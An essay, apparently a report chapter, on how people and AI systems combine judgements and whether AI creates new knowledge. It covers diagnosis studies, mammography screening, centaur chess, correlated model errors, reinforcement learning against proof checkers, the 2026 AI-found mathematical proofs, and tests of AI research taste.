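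A more realistic use for independence is to add a few people who think differently. Adding another typical member to the group of 100 raises its effective number from 4.808 to 4.810. Adding an equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's raises it to about 5.8, more than another million typical members would, if the final estimate gives the outsider's view enough weight.

### How people do when they decide with an AI

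In experiments on joint decisions, a person usually sees the AI's answer before giving a final one, so the person's judgement is no longer independent. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

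The same group's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which updates itself as new studies appear, has found much the same thing with many more results. Across 1,955 comparisons, people working with AI outscored people working alone by about half a standard deviation (0.53). Only 171 of these comparisons also measured the AI by itself, so more than nine in ten can't show whether the person contributed anything that the AI alone would have lacked. In those 171, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The earlier review's estimate of 0.23 falls within that interval, so the shortfall may not have changed.

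These averages hide large differences between tasks. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points out that in the 2024 review, combinations outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is roughly what the track-record argument predicts. The paper also notes that gains are well documented when researchers statistically combine independent human and AI judgements. People may therefore know something useful but use it poorly when they make the final decision. The review also found that combinations did better on content-creation tasks, where there is more to do than accept or reject an answer.

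*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone. The model raised people's accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points, and a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised it by 16. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they cannot simply have been copying its answers. The paper attributes this to people's skill at getting useful material from the model, checking it for errors and relying on it to the right degree. Both models are well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger model would leave fewer errors for people to find.

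### Diagnosis and breast screening

In medicine, AI now often has a better record than doctors. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a program that leads a language model through a diagnosis step by step. The model has to gather the patient's history, choose tests and revise its diagnosis as results come in. Researchers usually tested earlier systems on multiple-choice questions. In Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King of Microsoft says that no patient ever came to him with "a nice summary".

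EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes a study that used simulations of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, found the right diagnosis in 83% of them. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked individually rather than in teams of specialists, and simulated cases cannot show whether using the system would improve patients' outcomes.

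The comparison also leaves out a physician working with the system. If the two made their errors independently, a physician with references would have found the diagnosis in about 19 of the 52 or so cases that MAI-DxO missed. The real number is probably lower, because cases the system misses are likely to be hard for physicians too. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which researchers will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent ones. That should show how far their errors overlap.

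MAI-DxO also has a built-in second opinion. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that a single model plays five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diseases, another picks tests, a third argues against the view the others favour, and the remaining two watch costs and review the work. One patient had been falling for months, had weak legs, bruises and bleeding gums, and had lost teeth. Without the panel, GPT-5 focused on nerve disorders, ordered many tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's stomach-bypass surgery and lack of fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy.

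So a model can catch some of its own errors if part of the system is assigned to object. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), found that the panel improved models from six families. Neither result separates the objector's effect from that of the other four roles. All five doctors are also the same model, so a fact it never learned will be missing from every opinion.

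Physicians came closer to the AI's accuracy in a study of real emergency patients that *Science* published in April 2026. Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission to hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or nearly correct 67% of the time, compared with 55% for physicians. With accuracies that close, the model and the physicians would each often be right where the other was wrong, unless they failed on the same patients. The model worked from patients' medical profiles and histories, whereas a doctor at the bedside can also see how the patient looks and moves.

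Breast screening offers evidence from actual care. Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

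Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that, in interim results, radiologists had 44% less reading work.

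The trial shows that AI can take over much of the second reader's job. It doesn't show that AI could replace the remaining reader too, because no group had screening by AI alone. The software also reversed the roles in the second-opinion calculation, because it flagged where people should look again.

### Chess after the engines became stronger

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that are better than they are. In eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, entrants could play as a person, a program or a "centaur", a team in which the person consulted a program and chose the move. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, report that centaurs consistently finished first, although programs were already stronger than any human player. Successful players said it was important to know where their program was weaker than they were.

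The evidence from the quality of the moves is less clear. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program to grade freestyle entries and a similar number of computer performances from the same years. Of the 100 performances that most often matched the later program's choice of move, 85 came from freestyle events. But when the study ranked performances by average error size, freestyle entries did slightly worse than the computers. Winning a tournament may depend on a few important decisions that barely affect such averages.

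People kept finding such decisions for about another decade in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and think for days. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes his 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, he played a new move that both people and engines had overlooked and that seemed at first to lose a piece. In another game, engines recommended a line that led to a drawn endgame, but Edwards found a different one that won for reasons too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

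Then much stronger engines arrived. Edwards won the world correspondence chess title in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws, after spending thousands of hours trying in vain to win one of the drawn games. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from his opponent's clerical error, and the other was against a player who appears to have forfeited nearly all his games. Leaving out that player's games, the column counted only one ordinary decisive result in the event's 120 games.

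Part of the explanation is that chess has a ceiling, since a game between two nearly perfect players is a draw and neither can do better. Medicine has no such limit at present, because a patient may have symptoms nobody has recorded. But software has taken over even the job of choosing between chess engines. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says that the person in a centaur team often decided which program to trust when two disagreed, rather than adding any chess judgement. It describes a system that combines up to ten differently trained programs, makes that choice itself and plays better than AlphaZero, the program it started from.

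Shoresh and Loewenstein tested how much a weaker partner could still contribute. They paired Maia, a program that imitates a strong amateur, with Leela, which learned only from games against itself. When the two recommended different moves, a third program chose between them. With partners of similar strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 against a standard opponent and Leela 0.35, where 1 would mean winning every game. The team scored at most 0.50 when a strong chess engine chose between their moves. It scored 0.54 when the chooser was trained only on which partner did better in which positions and was not given the suggested moves. It scored 0.80 when the chooser could simulate how both partners and the opponent would continue.

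As Leela became stronger, the gains from realistic choosers shrank and then disappeared, but the chooser that could simulate the game still made considerable gains. So the weaker player still had better ideas in a few important positions, but no usable method could identify those positions. In other fields too, a person could keep seeing things that the AI misses long after it stops being possible to reliably tell those insights from the person's much more numerous mistakes.

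### Shared errors and convergence

If a second opinion is valuable mainly because it differs, another AI might be a cheaper source of one than a person. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models differ by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they had both answered wrongly. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The paper found that models shared errors, and that the overlap was substantially greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

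The second finding suggests that models converge on the same mistakes as they improve, but the questions may partly explain this result. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, as the paper acknowledges, so accurate models may choose them more often. Another possible explanation is that a model that gets nearly everything right fails mostly on questions with one very plausible wrong answer.

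Shared errors limit what a second AI can catch. The AI in the earlier example is wrong on 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If a second AI is just as accurate but makes 30 of the same mistakes, the two disagree on only 40 questions, and the first is wrong on 20 of those. Resolving these disagreements takes two checks per error found, compared with nine when a person gives the second opinion. But the AIs agree on the other 30 errors, so comparing them can't reveal those. An independent person who is right 70% of the time would flag 21 of the 30, but finding them would take about 300 checks, or about 14 per error. On these numbers, the hospital should compare two AI systems first, and add the physician's separate opinion if a missed error is serious enough to justify 14 checks.

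That calculation assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that they may not be, because scientists and AI systems rely on much of the same literature and data and share many conventional assumptions. If a textbook is wrong about a disease, the physician and both systems may all have learned the mistake from it. People who consult AI all day could also come to share more of its errors, even if they lose no skill.

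There is some evidence that AI makes people's work more alike. In an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, about 300 people wrote very short stories, and some of them could get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, especially when the writers were less creative themselves. But those stories also resembled one another more than the stories people wrote unaided. Each writer gained while the collection lost some variety, much as 101 voters can each become more accurate while their majority becomes less accurate.

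A year later *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that the models themselves are alike, so switching between them would not help much. In its best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example by several methods, including labelling what each answer compared time to, and found that the two clusters did not hold up. They also objected that the original paper had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, since any two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor about time and a soup recipe. Some similarity remained after they corrected for this, and they do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

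They did find that changing the prompt reliably makes the answers more varied, whereas *Artificial Hivemind* argued that the fix must come from training. So much of the loss of variety may come from how people use AI. The chess system of ten programs also benefits from variety, because its designers trained the programs to play differently. A user could likewise ask a model for ten different explanations of a patient's fever rather than the best one. But most users want one good answer, and they don't notice when thousands of others get the same one.

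## Whether AI creates knowledge or passes on what people already know

When a physician and her AI system disagree, a biopsy can show which was right, and a good enough specialist might already have known the answer. Other questions have no answer that anyone could look up. If AI can only apply what people already know, people will have to supply every new idea, however accurate AI becomes.

### Training on people's answers and training on results

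In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham traces the difference between knowledge-sharing and knowledge-creating AI to how developers train large language models (LLMs). Developers traditionally used human judgement as the standard for a right answer. More recently, they have also trained models against sources of truth that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Cunningham places sharing and creating knowledge at opposite ends of a continuum and thinks AI is clearly moving towards creating.

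A knowledge-sharing model first learns to predict text that people wrote. Developers then train it to give answers that paid raters or customers prefer. Both steps reward agreement with people. If the raters cannot tell a valid proof of an unsolved problem from a plausible mistake, their ratings will not push the model towards the valid proof.

Such a model can still outdo any individual. Cunningham imagines three workers, each of whom does some tasks more cheaply than the other two. The model matches the cheapest worker at each task, so it is better overall than any one of them but no better than the best of them at a given task. He allows a few exceptions, such as a model that learns from thousands of people and may average out their random errors, as a majority vote does in Condorcet's theorem.

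To get past the best human level, developers use reinforcement learning with a quick, reliable test of the kind the uneven scenario depends on. For proofs, the procedure is roughly as follows.

1. The developer gives the model a statement to prove.
2. The model makes many separate attempts.
3. A program checks each attempt and scores it 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not.
4. The training software changes the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely and attempts like the others less likely.
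5. The developer repeats this with a great many statements.

Suppose two of 64 attempts pass, so the average score is 2/64, or about 0.03. In a common version of the method, the weight on each attempt is its score minus that average, so each valid proof gets about +0.97 and each failure about −0.03. Nobody had to know a proof beforehand, and nobody's opinion of the proofs affected the scores, so human ability doesn't limit how good the model can become. But if all 64 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so it has to build up to harder problems by training on ones it sometimes solves.

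Easy checks also help after training. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and the attempts are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that 500 attempts will include at least one solution, and the checker will pick it out. Without a checker, somebody would have to find about five right answers among 500 plausible ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses such checks. Language models repeatedly rewrite a program, and automatic scoring shows which changes help. Cunningham stresses that such methods are general. AlphaFold, an earlier DeepMind system, made discoveries only about the shapes of proteins, but people can quickly adapt the newer methods to almost any problem whose solutions can be scored.

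### Who uses each kind, and who may

Cunningham expects knowledge-sharing models to be most useful to people who know least about the question. Junior staff would then use them more than senior staff, and lawyers would use them relatively more for medical questions and doctors for legal ones. Cunningham also expects more use where documentation is plentiful, so people would use them more for popular programming languages than for a company's private one. One query gives the user roughly an expert's view, and further queries on the same problem add little.

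A model that creates knowledge is different because more computation keeps improving its results. Using billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to solve one problem can be worthwhile if the solution applies widely. New knowledge is also worth more to a buyer if no one else has it. Cunningham therefore predicts that AI companies will use their best discovery systems themselves or license the results to partners, rather than sell general access to the systems.

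He supports this with a small economic model. Suppose 100 people can each work for one day, the best recipe for some product takes two days of work per unit, and the second-best takes four. The person with the best recipe hires the other 99. Competition from the second-best recipe sets their pay at a quarter of a unit a day, while each produces half a unit. Total output is 50 units, and the recipe's owner makes a profit of about 25.

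If everyone learns the two-day recipe from a knowledge-sharing model, output stays at 50 and the profit disappears. If a knowledge-creating model gives the owner alone a one-day recipe, output rises to 100 and the profit to about 74. If the owner shared that recipe with everyone, output would still be 100, but the profit would again be zero.

Events since February have partly borne out the prediction. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the hundreds of mathematical results that the company published in October, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Anthropic has deliberately made a public model, Claude Fable 5, less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. But both companies published their theorems freely. Theorems bring prestige but little revenue, so the real test of Cunningham's prediction is what companies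 do with faster algorithms or new drugs, which outsiders may not hear about. Companies also hold models back for safety reasons, and outsiders would see the same behavior in either case.

### Why many people in 2025 expected nothing new

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models had memorised practically every known fact but "haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery". This was puzzling because some discoveries require little originality. A person who remembered the whole medical literature would surely notice that a drug for one disease acts on the cause of another. That would be only a combination in Boden's sense, and the models had more ideas to combine than any person ever had. If they still found nothing, they may have lacked something that more facts would not provide.

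In March 2025, Thomas Wolf responded to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which predicted that AI would compress a century of scientific discoveries into five to ten years. In remarks reported by Fortune (2025), Wolf said that a language model learns to predict the most likely continuation of a text, whereas people want the most interesting result from great discoveries or works of art. An Einstein in a data centre, he argued, would have to "ask questions nobody else has thought of or dared to ask". The argument is strongest for discoveries that begin with doubt. If nearly every textbook makes the same assumption, a model is less likely to question it, both because it was trained to predict text like theirs and because it was trained to please its users.

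In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that it is a mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents. They compared them to writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned, and to markets and bureaucracies, which condense large amounts of information into prices or categories that people can act on. A cultural technology can change the world without discovering anything, as print did. On this view, though, models that summarise what people have written depend on people continuing to find things out, just as a printing press depends on authors.

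The cultural-technology argument is strong for a model that learns only from text. Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, has long contrasted imitation with the way children learn by acting on the world and seeing what happens. A model that submits 64 proofs and gets feedback on which two are valid learns a little like those children, though in a very narrow domain. So even in 2025 the argument left room for an exception for models that learn from the results of their actions, and developers had already started to build them.

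### What AI found in 2026

METR is a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. Its August 2026 note, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, looks for changes in the overall pace of discovery. This avoids arguments over how much credit AI deserves for any one finding. If AI is speeding up discovery, the number of discoveries per month should rise, whoever makes them.

The clearest rise was in reported software flaws. People reported nine security vulnerabilities in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in 2025, and 36 by late June 2026. OpenSSL, which encrypts much internet traffic, had six in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and METR confirmed that AI had discovered at least 18 of those 39. Many of the flaws were minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI or to AI security firms, 12 were of low severity. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more known vulnerabilities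 across all software in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited.

METR reported that mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 new combinatorics papers in July, up from 377 in January, though the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists. One was the Jacobian conjecture, to which Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample.

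For optimisation, METR followed seven long-running efforts to make some computation faster or better, including a chess engine, file compression and the training of small neural networks. Progress did not clearly speed up in any of them. This was the most surprising result, because timing a computation is one of the easiest ways to check an improvement. The researchers suggest that people may have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities than on optimisation, that the problems may be harder for language models, or that AI companies may be keeping their improvements secret.

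METR's cautious verdict on mathematics was out of date within weeks. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI classed 63% of them as full solutions to open problems and another 27% as solutions of special cases. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the model failed on more than nine in ten. On average, each result took about as much computation as a ChatGPT Pro subscriber uses in three hours. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Within four days, three results had been withdrawn and 14 repaired, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

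Three more results came from theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with *n*, and researchers had assumed it in many proofs that other problems are hard. In October AI refuted it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of its own refutation with no human input. Eight months earlier, Cunningham had used 3-SAT to illustrate his idea that countless practical problems reduce to a few dozen deep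 ones, on which he expected AI companies to spend heavily.

A month later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the more famous P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the two same-day releases in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant of a large matrix can be computed quickly, but the proofs establish that no method computes the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix.

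The third concerned one of METR's seven flat series. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^ω operations, and the best proved upper limit on ω had fallen by 0.0024 in six improvements after 2010, to 2.371339. OpenAI's models proved that ω is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). This lowers the limit about 50 times as much as those six improvements did together. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2.

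The autumn's results look less like a run of lucky picks when taken together. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, which a long search might turn up without much understanding, since a single one is enough to refute a general statement. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those that people had obtained over the past decade.

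METR suggests that the change in training may be one reason Patel's remark became outdated so quickly. It can hardly be the whole reason, since by Cunningham's dating the change had been under way for about eight months when Patel spoke. The later systems also used far more computation on each problem and were better in general.

### What people contributed to the Riemann proof

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis that the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function all lie on the vertical line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. The positions of these zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude.

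People knew the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving long before AI, and 150 years of work had shown how it connects to the rest of number theory. This preparation is easier to overlook for less famous problems. Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions, some of them ambiguous. Thomas Bloom collected them on a website and worked out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The AI systems that later solved Erdős problems started from Bloom's wording.

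*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he also directed Claude. He was trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. The proof descends from an argument by Stepanov that settles a related problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude came to consider chains of theta lifts, which are transformations between families of highly symmetric functions, with each link in the chain imitating multiplicity.

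For a sum over numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of length √*X*. Alpöge writes that this line would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and that there were tens of others like it. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he says. His timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, and ends on 16 November. So the proof drew on a rival company's AI as well as on his own ideas.

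It is hard to know how much his guidance mattered, because nobody has reported what the same model does without it. An earlier attempt offers a rough comparison. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, prompted an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work.

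It did not prove the hypothesis, but Scientific American reports that it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland took this as a sign that AI could do research "as opposed to just solving specific problems". The comparison with Alpöge's proof is loose because the model in August was older and the ideas from the autumn did not exist yet. Many problems clearly don't need a mathematician to steer the AI, since OpenAI says that almost all its October results came from one agent and one prompt.

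The last human contribution was checking, and people did surprisingly little of it by reading. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what volunteers did over the following day:

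- They confirmed that the hypothesis itself was stated correctly, using a version that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
- Dozens of them compiled the code and got the same result.
- They used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in the library.
- They ran the proof through several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages.

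Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran independent programs to check the proof, with help from Claude Code, and one of them checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes. Even in this best case for quick checking, the definition at the start still needed human judgement, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### New proofs and new concepts

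By Wolf's standard, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might count as a brilliant move in an existing game rather than the invention of a new one. One could fairly ask whether any evidence could meet that standard, but mathematicians care about much the same distinction.

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding" rather than theorems by themselves. Bessis says his own second-best theorem is shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right, and that the preliminaries are even easier. Most of the achievement was finding the definitions that made the proof easy, which someone who looked only at the proof's length or difficulty would miss.

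A proof that nobody can take in is nearly the opposite case. The written proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but very few could yet explain why. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument enormously, probably soon. The quick simplifications of the 3-SAT result suggest that this is possible.

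The October results contain a good deal that looks new. One of them shows that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region. Its proof introduces a new sieve (a technique for counting primes), but its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues tentatively suggest that little in it is original. Another result answers whether an algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions. People had been stuck because they could not find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, and the model's proof does not need one.

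In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes how OpenAI's model used a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another borrowed from the study of dynamical systems. Sauer had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun, and the model used both the trick and the paper in its solutions to two problems that, he writes, "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative. Patel had expected a system with so much in its memory to make connections of this sort, and the two solutions show that models can make them.

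Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, goes further and credits all 372 papers with clever new ideas. He knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but he expects some uses to follow once people understand the ideas and build on them, unless people leave that work to AI as well.

In Boden's terms, AI has combined familiar ideas and explored established styles of reasoning at the level of the best mathematicians. It is much less clear whether AI has transformed a style, as Kekulé's ring did for chemistry. Chains of theta lifts might turn out to be such a change, but a concept transforms a style when other people find that they think better with it, and that takes longer than a few weeks. If mathematicians were teaching a definition introduced by an AI in a few years, and using it for problems the AI never saw, that would be strong evidence.

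AI has an even weaker record of coming up with questions. People came up with the Riemann hypothesis, the complexity theorists' hypotheses and the 4,000 questions that OpenAI posed. In August Claude did change the question it was working on, to how far it could raise the proven share of zeros, but number theorists had been raising that share for decades. Whether people keep an advantage in choosing what to work on depends on research taste, which there is no quick, easy way to check.

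### Outside mathematics

Other fields also provide evidence, but it follows the same pattern. A security flaw is easy to confirm, because a working attack proves that it exists. Anthropic reports that a researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview improved on known attacks against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The new attack halves the scheme's effective key size, and Anthropic published code that runs it, so anyone can check that it works. Experts had already had plenty of opportunity to find the weakness, because HAWK had reached the third round of a public competition in which cryptographers try to break one another's designs.

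AlphaEvolve found a more efficient way to schedule work in Google's data centres. It also sped up one important step in the company's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. A large improvement to one part can make little difference to the whole, which may help to explain why METR's optimisation series stayed flat. Another system, TTT-Discover, set records in mathematics, in programming contests and in removing noise from measurements of single cells, a biology problem that also had a score to improve.

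Discoveries about nature usually take more than reasoning. Many people expect laboratory work to slow AI down, since an automated biologist still has to wait for cells to grow. Cunningham thinks this depends on the field. Someone has to collect the facts if they are largely independent of one another, but if a simple structure underlies them, thinking harder about existing data brings large gains. He notes that many fields turned out to be simpler than they looked. Mathematics is the extreme case because it needs no new data, so success there shows that AI can do the thinking but not how far thinking alone will go in medicine or ecology.

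METR's researchers point out that physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge one another's work qualitatively, and that fields with a single measure of progress tend to be those where results are easy to check. This makes AI's record hard to interpret, because discoveries that are easy to verify are also easy to count. If an AI were contributing equally well to a field such as evolutionary theory, the statistics would capture less of its work.

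### Which version of the claim survives

Patel's version described the record up to April 2025 and no longer holds. The stronger claim, that a system trained on human writing cannot produce knowledge that the writing doesn't contain, is also false. No one had written down a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, and a large body of research assumed that none existed, so the models' training strongly favoured repeating that assumption. This also counts against Wolf's prediction that AI would be unable to doubt what it had learned, at least where a proof checker rewards correct doubts.

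The view of AI as a cultural technology, one that passes on what people already know, still fits much of what people do with it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about a rash wants to know what dermatologists know, and a novel answer would be a worse one. But the view describes a limit on what models can do only for models that never test their answers against anything except human opinion.

Two narrower claims have not been refuted. The first is that AI has yet to give a field new concepts or questions that change how people work in it. This is plausible, but it rests on only a few months of evidence, and influence takes years to show. The second is that AI creates little knowledge where nobody has an easy way to check the results. The evidence for this is mostly a lack of reported successes, but successes would also be scarce if people had not tried very hard or could not agree on what counted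 as success.

The intermediate-period scenario, in which AI adds few new ideas of any kind, therefore no longer describes mathematics. It may still describe fields such as history or public policy, in which case the world as a whole is in the uneven scenario. But that scenario also needs amending, because progress in chess engines and file compression has been easy to check for decades, and through August 2026 they improved at about their usual pace or not at all.

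## Questions without cheap checks, and how long people may keep an edge there

If people keep an advantage over AI anywhere, it will probably be on questions that later events may not settle. A biopsy can tell a physician within days whether her patient has lymphoma. But suppose she also sits on a committee that must spend next year's budget on either a screening programme or more nurses. She favours the nurses, and the hospital's AI recommends screening. The committee will never see how the option it rejects would have turned out. In ten years, its members could agree on everything that had happened and still disagree about whether they chose well.

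### Why AI learns less from these questions

Questions about strategy, society and values rarely allow the automatic scoring that reinforcement learning relied on for proofs.

Some outcomes come slowly. A government that reforms its schools waits a decade or more to see how the pupils do. Other outcomes are too rare to learn much from. If a leader picks the better of two options 60% of the time, it takes nearly 200 decisions to have a good chance of distinguishing them from someone flipping a coin, and few leaders make that many big decisions. Sometimes people agree on the outcome but dispute its cause, as historians do with the First World War. In philosophy there may be no outcome, since no event could show whether people owe anything to those not yet born.

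Choosing what to research has several of these problems. A biologist who picks one of ten projects finds out how it went, but not how the other nine would have gone, and the value of her result may not be clear for 20 years.

Developers can fall back on people's ratings, but these also reward answers that merely sound right.

Some people are therefore pessimistic. They expect companies to use reinforcement learning wherever they can score the results, so AI will speed up mathematics, programming and engineering. They expect it to get better at persuasion too, because people show quickly whether they are persuaded. They think philosophy, long-range strategy and much of economics will lag behind. They point out that you cannot yet give an AI a paper from a field you don't know, ask it to think hard about whether the conclusions are reasonable, and trust the answer. If they are right, societies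 will get new technologies faster without getting any better at deciding what to do with them.

Optimists reply that the human competition is not very strong. Strategists and public intellectuals get the same poor feedback, and the best of them work mostly from public information and careful analysis, which an AI could also do. Programming too has parts that no test can score, such as whether a design will be easy to change later, and models have improved at those. You can also test an AI strategist by running it again with one fact altered and seeing whether its advice changes sensibly, which you can't do with a person.

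In *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) thinks people often confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He believes AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks, and that how easily people can check a task is a matter of degree.

### What tests of AI's judgement found in 2026

AI did worst on a test about research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a Claude model write 135 AI safety research proposals and asked ten researchers in the field to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other with strong confidence, and a model has to say which proposal that researcher preferred.

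The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for the other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and the scores of the other 18 models were all consistent with guessing. With so many models and so few pairs, a model could reach 60% by luck, but Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, which suggests some real ability. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models, they scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…*, November 2026).

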